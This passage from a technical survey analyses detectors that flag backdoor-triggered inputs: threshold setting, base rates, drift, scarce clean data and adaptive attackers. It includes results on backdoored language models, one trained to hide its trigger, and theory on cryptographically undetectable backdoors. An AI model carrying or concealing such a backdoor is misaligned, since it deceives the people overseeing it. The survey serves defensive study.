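The framework works with any score. Xian and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance on the model's late hidden features, with the shrinkage described earlier. They derive this score from an idealised case in which clean data are normally distributed, the model is linear, and the trigger adds a fixed vector. In that case, the likelihood-ratio test compares an input's distance from the clean mean with its distance from the poisoned mean. A defender who has only clean examples can compute only the first distance.

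Across ten attacks, the score's AUROC averaged 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on traffic signs, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for STRIP. The score's lowest AUROC was 0.71, on traffic signs, against a trigger that works only on images from certain classes. The framework does not guarantee a detection rate, and Xian and colleagues note that proving one would require assumptions about the poisoned inputs.

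The theorem also treats the clean scores as independent draws from one distribution, but the algorithm uses the same clean set to estimate the mean and covariance and to set the threshold. To address this mismatch, Xian and colleagues split the data when choosing the amount of shrinkage. They fit the detector to one part and use a standard statistical test to check that the other part has similar scores. Passing the test does not prove that the scores match in the upper tail, where the threshold lies. Setting the threshold on examples not used for fitting would remove the problem.

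### When poisoned inputs are rare

A user who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on the detection rate D, the false-alarm rate F, and the share π of inputs that are poisoned:

share of alarms that are correct = πD / [πD + (1 − π)F].

For the white-box trigger on traffic signs, Fu and colleagues report a detection rate of 98.1% and a false-alarm rate of 2.95%. Applied to 100,000 inputs, these rates give:

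| Share of inputs poisoned | Poisoned inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 49,050 | 1,475 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,810 | 2,655 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 981 | 2,921 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 2,947 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2,950 | 0.03% |

The filter and its threshold are the same in every row, so an alarm always multiplies the odds that an input is poisoned by D/F, or about 33. That makes an alarm nearly conclusive when half of all inputs are poisoned, but when only one in 1,000 is, a flagged input is still very probably clean.

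Fu and colleagues tested on equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, as in the first row. Balanced sets are suitable for measuring detection rates, false-alarm rates and AUROC, which do not depend on the proportion of poisoned inputs. Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and F1, the main measures in *TED-LaST*, do depend on it. A filter that caught every poisoned input and flagged 5% of clean ones would have a precision of 95% on a balanced test, but only 2% if one input in 1,000 were poisoned.

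If one input in 1,000 is poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires roughly 1,000 held-out clean examples, ten times as many as Fu and colleagues use, and the detection rate might be much lower at the new threshold. The defender also doesn't know π, because the attacker decides how many poisoned inputs to send. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

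Some statistical methods directly limit the share of flagged inputs that are clean. Given a batch of m p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the kth lowest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k lowest. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs at or below α. But if a batch of 1,000 inputs contained a single poisoned one, and no clean input had a very low p-value, the poisoned input would be flagged at α = 10% only if its p-value were 0.0001 or lower. A conformal p-value can be that low only with at least 9,999 clean examples. A deployed filter also cannot wait for a batch, and Hennhöfer and colleagues note that versions for inputs arriving one at a time are more conservative.

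### Rejecting, reviewing and screening twice

If the filter rejects what it flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests it refuses, however rare attacks are. If one input in 1,000 is poisoned, the traffic-sign filter refuses 30 clean inputs for each poisoned one it stops. The filter is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 30 times as much harm as a refusal. That may well be true for a face-recognition lock on a vault, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

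Human review avoids the refusals but takes time. The same filter would send 3,045 of every 100,000 inputs to a reviewer, who would need about 51 hours, at a minute each, to find 98 poisoned inputs. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, when people stop trusting a system that is usually wrong. A reviewer can still help without recognising the trigger if they only have to supply the correct label. *IDEA* shows the reviewer the region of the screen that seems to control the agent's action. The centre of that region was inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for three of the five triggers, but in only 49% for another.

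Screening in two stages can reduce both problems. *IDEA* first applies a lenient Mahalanobis check, which sends about 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered ones to a slower audit. If one step in 1,000 is triggered, about one in 50 of the steps sent to the audit will be triggered. The audit flags about 15% of the clean steps it receives, so the overall false-alarm rate is roughly 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%. With the published average detection rate of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, about 12% of alarms would be correct.

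The first check adds 0.034 seconds to an agent step that takes 0.65 seconds, and the audit takes 0.79 seconds. Since about 3% of clean steps in the timing test needed the audit, the average delay was about 0.06 seconds.

When two filters run in sequence, the second filter's false-alarm rate has to be measured on the clean inputs that the first passes on to it. Multiplying the rates that the two filters have on all clean inputs would be wrong, because both may well flag the same inputs. *IDEA* avoids having to combine two rates by treating the two stages as one score. Steps that the first check clears get a score of minus infinity, and a single threshold for the combined score is set on held-out clean steps, so the 1% target applies to the whole system.

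### Thresholds chosen on the test data

In the BackdoorBench comparison, Keenan and colleagues gave each filter the threshold with the highest defence effectiveness rating on the test data, which a defender without poisoned inputs could not find. A simple case shows how much this can help. Suppose clean scores follow N(0, 1), poisoned scores have the same spread but a higher mean, the model answers every clean input correctly, and the backdoor always works. The rating is then (D − F + 1)/2. The table compares the best threshold for each trigger with one that clean data alone can set, at 5% false alarms:

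| Mean poisoned score | Best threshold: false alarms | Best threshold: detection | Best threshold: rating | 5% threshold: detection | 5% threshold: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0.98 | 99.1% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.84 | 63.9% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.69 | 26.0% | 0.60 |

The choice of threshold hardly matters for an obvious trigger, but for a subtle one, the threshold with the best rating flags nearly a third of clean inputs, too many for most services. This happens because the rating gives a percentage point of clean accuracy the same weight as a percentage point of attack success, no matter how rare attacks are.

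Choosing the best threshold also hides complete failures. A threshold that flags nothing scores 0.5, so no filter can score lower, even if it ranks clean inputs above poisoned ones. On warped CIFAR-10 images, TeCo and STRIP both scored exactly 0.500.

Keenan and colleagues fitted every filter's threshold to the test data, so their ranking of the filters is more trustworthy than the ratings themselves. The comparison with methods that repair the model is less fair, because those methods had no threshold fitted this way. For real use, they suggest a threshold that gives a chosen rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%.

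*IDEA* applied that stricter rule to its own method and 13 others, setting thresholds from clean steps alone with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. On a trigger that could appear anywhere on the screen and made the agent click on it, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.989 but caught only 53% of triggered steps. Another detector had a lower AUROC, 0.947, but caught 74%. On a faint full-screen pattern, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.882 but caught only 0.6%.

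Knowledge of poisoned inputs can also influence a method's design. *IDEA* chose the final form of its score after seeing results for all five triggers, so it then fixed the method and tested it on two more backdoored models not used in its development. The method caught 97.5% of triggered steps on one and 88.3% on the other, with false-alarm rates of 0.9% and 0.8%.

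## When clean data are scarce, incomplete or out of date

A threshold set on clean examples gives the intended false-alarm rate only if those examples resemble the clean inputs that arrive later. The examples may be too few, leave out whole classes, come from the model's own training data, contain hidden triggers, or be out of date. Depending on the problem, the filter flags more clean inputs, misses more poisoned ones, or does both.

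### Too few clean examples

In 2020, Fu and colleagues repeated five of their tests with three quarters, and then half, of the clean validation set:

| Trigger and task | Attack success: full set | Three quarters | Half | Clean accuracy: full set | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, traffic signs | 1.5% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Moving square, traffic signs | 0% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
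| Box and circle, CIFAR-10 | about 0% | 15.7% | 37.6% | 84.4% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Sunglasses, faces | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 88.0% | 83.2% | 76.4% |
| Red lipstick, faces | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 88.4% | 83.5% | 77.3% |

For the white box and for the box and circle, the smaller sets mainly hurt detection. For faces, detection did not suffer much, but false alarms rose. With only half of the nine clean images per person, the second classifier probably could not recognise many people. It would then disagree with the suspect model more often on both clean and poisoned images, which would explain why attack success with the lipstick trigger fell.

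The CIFAR-10 result is harder to explain, because half the set still contains 250 images per class. The novelty check had caught nearly all of the box-and-circle inputs, so its boundary must have moved. Fu and colleagues say only that a smaller set is less representative. They report one figure per setting, so part of the change could be chance.

Le and colleagues varied the size of the clean set for TED, which ranks an input's neighbours at each layer, and for TED++, which adds a distance limit. The mean AUROCs over nine attacks were:

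| Clean examples per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.992 | 0.952 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.967 | 0.906 | 0.957 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.946 | 0.650 | 0.878 |

A lower AUROC means more misses at a given false-alarm rate, or more false alarms at a given detection rate. With two examples per class, TED's AUROC against a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image fell from 0.992 to 0.368 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.932 to 0.140 on traffic signs. In both cases, TED then usually rated a clean image as more suspicious than a poisoned one.

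Keenan and colleagues' method, which is based on changing the model's weights, worked well with few trusted examples. With 50 trusted CIFAR-10 images, the class-based version had an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the method also uses 2,500 other clean CIFAR-10 images to guide the weight changes, and the test does not appear to have reduced that number.

### Missing classes

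A clean set can leave out whole kinds of input, especially rare ones. If a kind makes up 1% of normal traffic, a random set of 100 clean examples has a 37% chance of containing none of it, and a set of 30 has a 74% chance.

When the clean set lacks a class, the filter usually raises more false alarms. Suppose 10% of clean inputs come from the missing class and the filter flags all of them. If it also flags 5% of the other clean inputs, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%.

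How a class missing from the clean data affects detection depends on how the filter uses the model's label. The second classifier in the 2020 method cannot learn a label missing from its training data, so its output will differ from the suspect model's whenever the suspect model gives that label. The method therefore flags every clean input from the missing class, but it also flags every successful attack if that class is the attacker's target.

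TED++ can miss poisoned inputs when the clean set has no examples of the predicted class. It then has nothing to rank, so Le and colleagues substitute the model's most confident label among the classes the set does contain. Suppose a model labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit, the clean set has no speed-limit signs, and the next most likely label is "stop". TED++ then compares the image with stop signs and may find nothing unusual. But an ordinary speed-limit sign may look abnormal, because TED++ compares it with the wrong class.

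With 40% of classes missing from the clean data, TED++'s mean AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.957 to 0.869 on traffic signs. Its worst results were 0.777 and 0.784. On TinyImageNet, with two examples for each remaining class, the mean rose from 0.810 to 0.875. Le and colleagues suggest that ranking against fewer of the 200 classes reduces noise.

Clean examples can also cover every class but have the wrong form. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* measures this effect, although its test checks whole models instead of single inputs. For one type of object detector, whose classifier trains on regions around objects, the test classified 96.3% of models correctly with photographs cropped to single objects, but only 67.6% with whole scenes. Guessing would score 50%. For another type, which trains on whole images, the test classified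 100% of models correctly with whole scenes and 88.9% with crops.

### Reusing the model's training examples

Clean examples from the model's supplier or a public dataset may be images that the model was trained on. Models tend to be more confident on such images, so the images may get lower anomaly scores than new clean inputs. A threshold set on them would then be too low, so false alarms would rise, and the filter would catch more poisoned inputs only because it flags more inputs overall. Using different examples to fit the detector and set the threshold does not help if the model was trained on both groups. Keenan and colleagues therefore use clean images that the model was not trained on.

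Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared a backdoored network's hidden features on its own clean training images with its features on other clean images. On a two-dimensional map, the features of unseen images were noticeably shifted from those of the training images. Changing the brightness caused a moderate shift, and the features of synthetic images and photographs from another collection shifted furthest. They were studying how to repair models, so they did not measure how the shift would affect a filter's false alarms.

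### Poisoned examples in the clean set

Wei and colleagues extracted clean images from a poisoned training set by assuming they knew exactly which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to search for the poisoned images and would probably miss some.

Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such misses on their method. They used a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger was a picture blended into the whole image, and put images with the same trigger into the trusted set. The AUROCs for the three versions of the method were:

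| Share of trusted images with the trigger | Average correlation | Class-based correlation | Concordance version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

The class-based version had the highest AUROC at first but also the largest drop. It keeps only the best match among the classes, so it is vulnerable if the poisoned images are concentrated in one class. If they all carried the attacker's label, poisoned images making up 5% of the whole set would make up about a third of that class. When the trusted set was instead poisoned with an image-warping trigger, no AUROC changed by more than 0.002.

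Contamination does further harm through the threshold, which AUROC leaves out. Suppose a share c of a large held-out set carries the trigger, and the defender sets the threshold to flag a share α of that set. If F is the true false-alarm rate and D is the detection rate for that trigger, then

(1 − c)F + cD = α, so D ≤ α/c.

With a 5% target and 10% contamination, the filter can catch at most half of the poisoned inputs, and with a 1% target and 5% contamination, at most 20%, however well its scores separate clean inputs from poisoned ones. The false alarm rate also falls below the target, because poisoned examples make up part of the fraction above the threshold that the defender meant to be all clean. A defender who sees few alarms could easily mistake this for a good result.

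### Drift

Drift is a change in clean deployment data after the defender has collected the validation set. For example, a road-sign camera may get a new lens, or a service may gain users in another country. The detector's scores then shift while its threshold stays fixed.

Suppose clean scores follow N(0, 1), so that a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them. If drift raises every clean score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.145 standard deviations above the new mean, and the filter flags 12.6% of clean inputs. A shift of a full standard deviation raises the rate to 26%. The table also includes poisoned inputs whose scores have the same spread and average 3 before the drift, on the assumption that drift raises them by the same amount.

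| Shift in all scores, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 64% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 80% |
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 97% |
| +1 | 26% | 99% |

AUROC is 0.983 in every row because the clean and poisoned scores move together, so a good AUROC on drifted data doesn't mean that the old threshold still works. Upward drift is easy to notice because users complain about false alarms. Downward drift is harder to notice because the filter raises fewer alarms while missing more attacks.

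Drift can also raise the scores of clean inputs without changing those of poisoned inputs. If clean scores rise by one standard deviation, detection stays at 91%, but resetting the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% lowers detection to 64%.

An upward shift multiplies the false-alarm rate by more when the target is lower. With a 1% target, a shift of half a standard deviation raises false alarms to 3.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises them to 9.2%. The larger shift produces about nine times the target rate, compared with about five times for the 5% target.

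Operators cannot tell drift from an attack by the number of alarms alone. If the filter in the table starts to flag 12.6% of its inputs instead of 5%, clean scores may have shifted by half a standard deviation, or there may be no drift and about 9% of inputs may now carry the trigger.

There is little direct evidence on how backdoor filters handle drift. The abstract of Fu and colleagues' 2020 paper mentions effectiveness under domain shift, but the paper reports no such experiment. In the closest test, Keenan and colleagues added random noise to every trusted image to imitate poor data collection. The class-based version, which usually did best on CIFAR-10, was the most sensitive to the resulting mismatch. At the strongest of three noise levels, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while the average correlation stayed at about 0.985.

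Keenan and colleagues also adapted their method to detect images that differ from CIFAR-10. It reached an AUROC of 0.865 on fairly similar images and 0.904 on very different ones. This sensitivity is useful for finding unusual images, but in a backdoor filter it would cause false alarms whenever legitimate users began to send new kinds of image. Neither test measures how a filter performs as clean inputs change over time.

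The success of model repair depends heavily on how the available data differ from the original data. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy on clean inputs was 88.7% using unseen images from the original collection, 88.2% using images with altered brightness, and only 76.4% using photographs from another collection. Slightly adjusting each outside photograph to make the suspect model more confident in the correct label raised the last figure to 85.1%. That adjustment could harm a filter, because the adjusted examples would probably get lower novelty scores than real new inputs, as training examples do.

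### Learning from live inputs

A filter can also learn from the inputs it receives. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2022), in *A Feature-Based On-Line Detector to Remove Adversarial-Backdoors by Iterative Demarcation*, proposed a method of this kind called RAID. They designed it mainly for defenders with few clean examples. Fu, Sarmadi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

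1. Before deployment, the defender trains a second classifier on the hidden features of the clean examples. The defender also reduces those features to 40 principal components and fits a local outlier factor detector to them.
2. During deployment, RAID adds an input to a collection of suspects if the detector finds it novel or the two classifiers disagree.
3. At regular intervals, another local outlier factor detector removes the 20% of suspects that least resemble the others. The aim is to remove clean inputs that entered by mistake.
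4. RAID trains a two-class support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two labelled groups. The remaining suspects form the "poisoned" group and the original clean examples form the "clean" group.
5. The support vector machine screens live inputs until the next update, when RAID trains a new one on the enlarged collection.

RAID passes every input until the first update, so it offers no protection at the start.

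The clean sets in the 2024 tests were small, with 100 images per class for digits, 50 for traffic signs, 30 for CIFAR-10 and three for faces. With so little data, the two checks in step 2 would filter poorly on their own. For the sunglasses trigger, they cut attack success from almost 100% to 3.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.8% to 55.3%. When the trigger was a photo filter applied to traffic signs, 45.7% of attacks still succeeded.

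Fu and colleagues updated the support vector machine four times during the first 40% of the test stream and evaluated it on the rest. They report that it reduced attack success and kept clean accuracy high, even for the photo filter. This is plausible because, although the first checks missed many photo-filtered signs, the ones they caught gave the support vector machine examples of the trigger. Clean accuracy dropped significantly when Fu and colleagues left out step 3. Removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the suspects gave comparable results.

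### How RAID could learn drift as an attack

In the main tests, each live input was equally likely to be clean or poisoned, so most suspects really were poisoned. Fu and colleagues also report good results when 20% of inputs were poisoned. Attacks may be much rarer in real use, and drift adds more clean inputs to the collection. Suppose the first checks catch 97% of poisoned inputs and flag 5% of clean ones, and that drift then raises the second figure to 26%:

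| Share of live inputs poisoned | Clean share of suspects, no drift | Clean share of suspects, after drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 in 5 | 17% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 99.6% |

Step 3 removes a fifth of the suspects. When one input in five is poisoned and there is no drift, that could be enough to remove all the clean suspects, if step 3 removed only clean ones. When one input in 100 is poisoned, most of the remaining suspects are clean, so the support vector machine learns to flag ordinary inputs.

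Drifted inputs are particularly likely to survive step 3 because they tend to resemble one another. If a new lens gives every road-sign photograph a slight tint, the tinted photographs form a dense group among the suspects. The outlier detector keeps them and might discard a lone poisoned input instead. RAID then trains the support vector machine to separate the tinted photographs, labelled as poisoned, from the old untinted ones, labelled as clean. The tint easily distinguishes the two groups, so the filter may flag nearly every photograph from the new lens.

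Later updates bring in more tinted photographs instead of correcting the mistake, because RAID never adds to its clean examples or refits the two checks that choose suspects.

A defender might update the clean set by adding inputs that pass the filter. This lets the filter follow gradual drift, but any poisoned input it misses becomes an example of normal data. The method also discards the most unusual clean inputs at every round. Suppose there is no drift, and at each round the defender sets a new threshold that flags 5% of the clean inputs that passed the previous one. The first threshold flags 5% of clean inputs. The second flags those and 5% of the rest, or 9.75% in all, and the tenth flags 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

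### Human labels and fresh clean data

A person can break this loop by supplying the true label. A tinted stop sign then becomes another example of a stop sign, while a stop sign with a trigger is revealed as one the model mislabelled.

In Fu and colleagues' 2020 relabelling test, retraining raised clean accuracy for ten of the 11 networks, including from 80.0% to 83.6% for the triangle and square on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell only for the white box on traffic signs, from 92.8% to 91.4%. For every trigger, attack success either fell or stayed at or below 0.1%. For the photo filter, it fell from 7.8% to 3.4%. On ImageNet, relabelling together with a larger clean set of 50 images per class reduced attack success from 12% in the original test to 0.14%.

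The clean test images did not drift in these experiments, and retraining updated only the second classifier. If the novelty detector had begun to flag tinted photographs, it would have kept flagging them whatever labels the expert supplied. Drift would also increase the expert's work. At one minute per input, reviewing the alarms from 100,000 clean inputs takes about 83 hours at a 5% false-alarm rate and 433 hours at 26%.

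With fresh trusted examples, the defender can refit the whole filter and reset its threshold. The examples should come from a random sample of current inputs, including ones the filter passed, because flagged inputs overrepresent unusual cases. Checking 100 inputs at a minute each takes less than two hours, but a threshold based on so few is imprecise.

A person checking the inputs used to set a new threshold may not be able to see the trigger, but can set aside every input that the model labels wrongly. This removes the poisoned inputs on which the attack worked, except those that already belonged to the target class. It also removes clean inputs that the model mislabels. These may have higher anomaly scores than other clean inputs, so the new threshold could be slightly too low.

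## How far test results carry over to attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows the filter can choose a trigger that it detects poorly, so the detection rate from earlier tests may no longer apply. The false-alarm rate stays the same because the choice of trigger doesn't affect clean inputs.

Fu and colleagues tested their five-measurement filter on 15 triggers, and attack success after filtering averaged 3.0%. An attacker who picked the filter's worst case, warping on CIFAR-10, would have succeeded 12.4% of the time, and a real attacker could also use a trigger outside those 15. Researchers chose the tested triggers and the attacker will choose the next one, so no margin of error around 3.0% accounts for the attacker's choice. A margin of error would apply if the tested triggers had been drawn at random and later ones were similar.

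### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues' November 2025 survey covered 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Only about 58% of the papers addressed, even briefly, an "adaptive" attacker, meaning one who knows the defence. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences.

According to the survey's conclusion, 73% of defences were tested only on handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10. The introduction gives the same figure without the word "only". The full ImageNet collection (ImageNet-1K) appears in about 20% of the papers. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. About 5% of the papers report running time.

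Most of the papers do not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all researchers tested only backdoored models and left out the false-alarm rate on clean ones.

### Two input filters on harder images

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, covering 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. Two of the defences, SCALE-UP and BaDExpert, screen inputs while the model is in use. SCALE-UP brightens images, and BaDExpert uses a fine-tuned copy of the model. The table shows average attack success with each filter on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K.

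| Training images poisoned | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-100 | SCALE-UP, ImageNet-1K | BaDExpert, CIFAR-100 | BaDExpert, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 33.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 78.9% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 69.0% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 68.8% |

Without any defence, attack success averaged about 74% on both datasets, across five attacks on CIFAR-100 and the three that worked on ImageNet-1K. So neither filter stopped most attacks on either dataset. SCALE-UP did worse on the harder images, while BaDExpert did somewhat better.

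SCALE-UP also lowered average accuracy on models with no backdoor, from about 80% to 62% on CIFAR-100 and from about 69% to 20% on ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-100 drop is consistent with the high false-alarm rates that Hou and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. With BaDExpert, average accuracy was 82% on CIFAR-100 and 79% on ImageNet-1K, higher than without a filter. A filter cannot raise accuracy if flagged clean inputs count as errors, so the averages probably cover different sets of runs or leave out flagged inputs.

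The 33.4% in the top row is also odd, because a model without a backdoor should almost never give the attacker's label. Something other than missed triggers must have contributed to SCALE-UP's failure on ImageNet-1K. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and say that this probably made several look worse than they are. Still, none of the five attacks targeted either filter, so a change of dataset and research team was enough to produce poor results.

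### Does a backdoor have to leave a trace?

Fu and colleagues argue that their filter should work on new triggers. A trigger has to override the output the model would otherwise give for the image, so they claim that it must influence the output more than ordinary features do. If they are right, an attacker could not remove this difference in influence without disabling the backdoor.

If adding a trigger changes an image's label, the model must compute something different for the image with the trigger than for the same image without it. That difference doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect the poisoned image, because the filter doesn't have the clean original for comparison. It can detect a poisoned stop sign only if the model's computation for that sign differs from its computation for clean images in general, including real speed-limit signs that get the same label.

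Experiments suggest that prompts containing a trigger often differ detectably from harmless prompts in a model's hidden features. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes a test on 40 backdoored language models. For each trigger, the researchers fitted a simple classifier at every layer to hidden features from prompts that did or did not set off the backdoor. Some of the harmless prompts contained only the last word of the trigger, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising that word. The AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.935, but it depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained, averaging 0.998 for one training method and 0.865 for another. These classifiers were fitted to examples of the trigger, whereas a filter fitted to clean data has to find the same difference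 without them.

Poisoned data may differ from clean data in ways that a given filter doesn't measure. Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that looks for poisoned examples in a training set. Each example has two coordinates, and the detector checks one weighted combination of them. The poisoned examples changed the trained classifier's decision boundary but left the distribution of that combination unchanged. With about half of the 150 examples poisoned, the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it found nothing unusual.

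They also prove a general limit for filters that check single inputs. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, and clean and poisoned cases are equally likely, then for every filter there is some pair of clean and poisoned distributions on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the filter is given the exact clean distribution and has access to the model's training data, and even if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.999. The number of possible digital images is finite, but this hardly helps. For the related task of deciding whether a whole model is backdoored, guaranteeing at most 10% error on images of CIFAR-10's size would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples.

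The theorem covers every possible distribution of clean data, but real photographs are far from arbitrary, so a filter may still work well against particular kinds of trigger. Pichler and colleagues conclude that the filter's designers have to make assumptions about the data or the attacker, and that a fair test lets the attacker adapt to the defence rather than the defence to the attacker.

Three of the four people who built the five-measurement filter also co-wrote that paper, and they had been similarly cautious about the filter itself. They had "not so far been able to devise a straightforward way" to build a backdoor that evades all five measurements, but they did not rule one out and saw a hint of one in the warped CIFAR-10 images. The designers' own failure to build such a backdoor is weak evidence that none exists.

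In the results from earlier sections, triggers designed to blend in and a language model trained to hide its trigger both defeated some measurements of hidden features. In each case, though, another measurement could still tell most poisoned and clean inputs apart.

### Recognising a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the question as a game in which the attacker knows the defender's method from the start:

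1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a class F of permitted functions. The function gives every input the label 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh input from D, or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to tell which.

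The defender sees the full description of the function it is given and can draw more inputs from D, labelled by that function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as clean inputs, so P and Q are identical. A filter that examined only the input would be right half the time, and it could do better only by also examining the function. The trigger also has to be drawn at random because, as Christiano and colleagues note, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger.

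With unlimited computing power, the highest confidence the defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity proportional to dε. The number d is the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. The defender reaches this confidence by learning a replacement function from about 1/(5ε) labelled inputs and using it to predict the label of the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function in hand. Each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where f and f* differ, so most of the replacements learn the original behaviour.

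The proof limits the failure rate to about 15dε. For d = 100, this limit is 0.15% when ε is one in a million, but it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing when ε is one in a thousand. In the road-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the networks with and without a backdoor differed by 0.7 percentage points in clean accuracy, so they disagreed on at least 0.7% of clean images, which makes ε at least 0.007. At ε = 0.007, the limit is better than guessing only if d, the VC dimension, is below five, but for a large neural network d is usually in the millions or more.

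Real defenders also have limited time. If a class is efficiently learnable from examples, it is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same method with a fast learning algorithm. But some classes are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a shared random function.

Christiano and colleagues show, under two standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method does noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, even with the full description of the function. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. The functions f and f* give opposite answers at x*, but the defender cannot find this difference in a practical amount of time.

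Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that an attacker who only poisons data cannot hide a backdoor this thoroughly. The training process has to learn the trigger from a limited number of labelled examples, so a defender could rerun that process. But that defender has inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger, which a clean validation set does not provide.

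Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. If inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf at depth k, reached after k tests, receives one input in 2ᵏ. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of inputs reach a depth of 20 or more. If the original and backdoored trees label the trigger differently but disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰ overall, the trigger's depths in the two trees must add up to more than 40. Its depth in the original tree is almost always below 20, so its depth in the backdoored tree is above 20. The defender can therefore flag inputs that reach deep leaves, which takes one run of the tree and no clean examples.

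The same idea can fail for logical formulas, which combine inputs through AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, although every gate receives each combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. A filter that flags rare activity at individual gates would flag nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where n is the number of input bits.

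The game and a clean-data filter rest on different assumptions:

| | Game | Filter with a clean validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of trigger | Random | The attacker's |
| Poisoned and clean inputs | Same distribution | Different distributions |
| Access to the model | Full description | Labels, or hidden features |
| Clean examples | As many as the defender has time to use | A fixed set, sometimes only 30 |
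| Limit on changes to clean behaviour | Known (ε) | Unknown |

In the game, the random trigger and full access favour the defender, but the identical distributions favour the attacker. The theorems therefore don't establish whether a clean-data filter will work. A filter may easily catch a yellow square on a stop sign, for instance, because clean signs don't have one.

### What a convincing test would include

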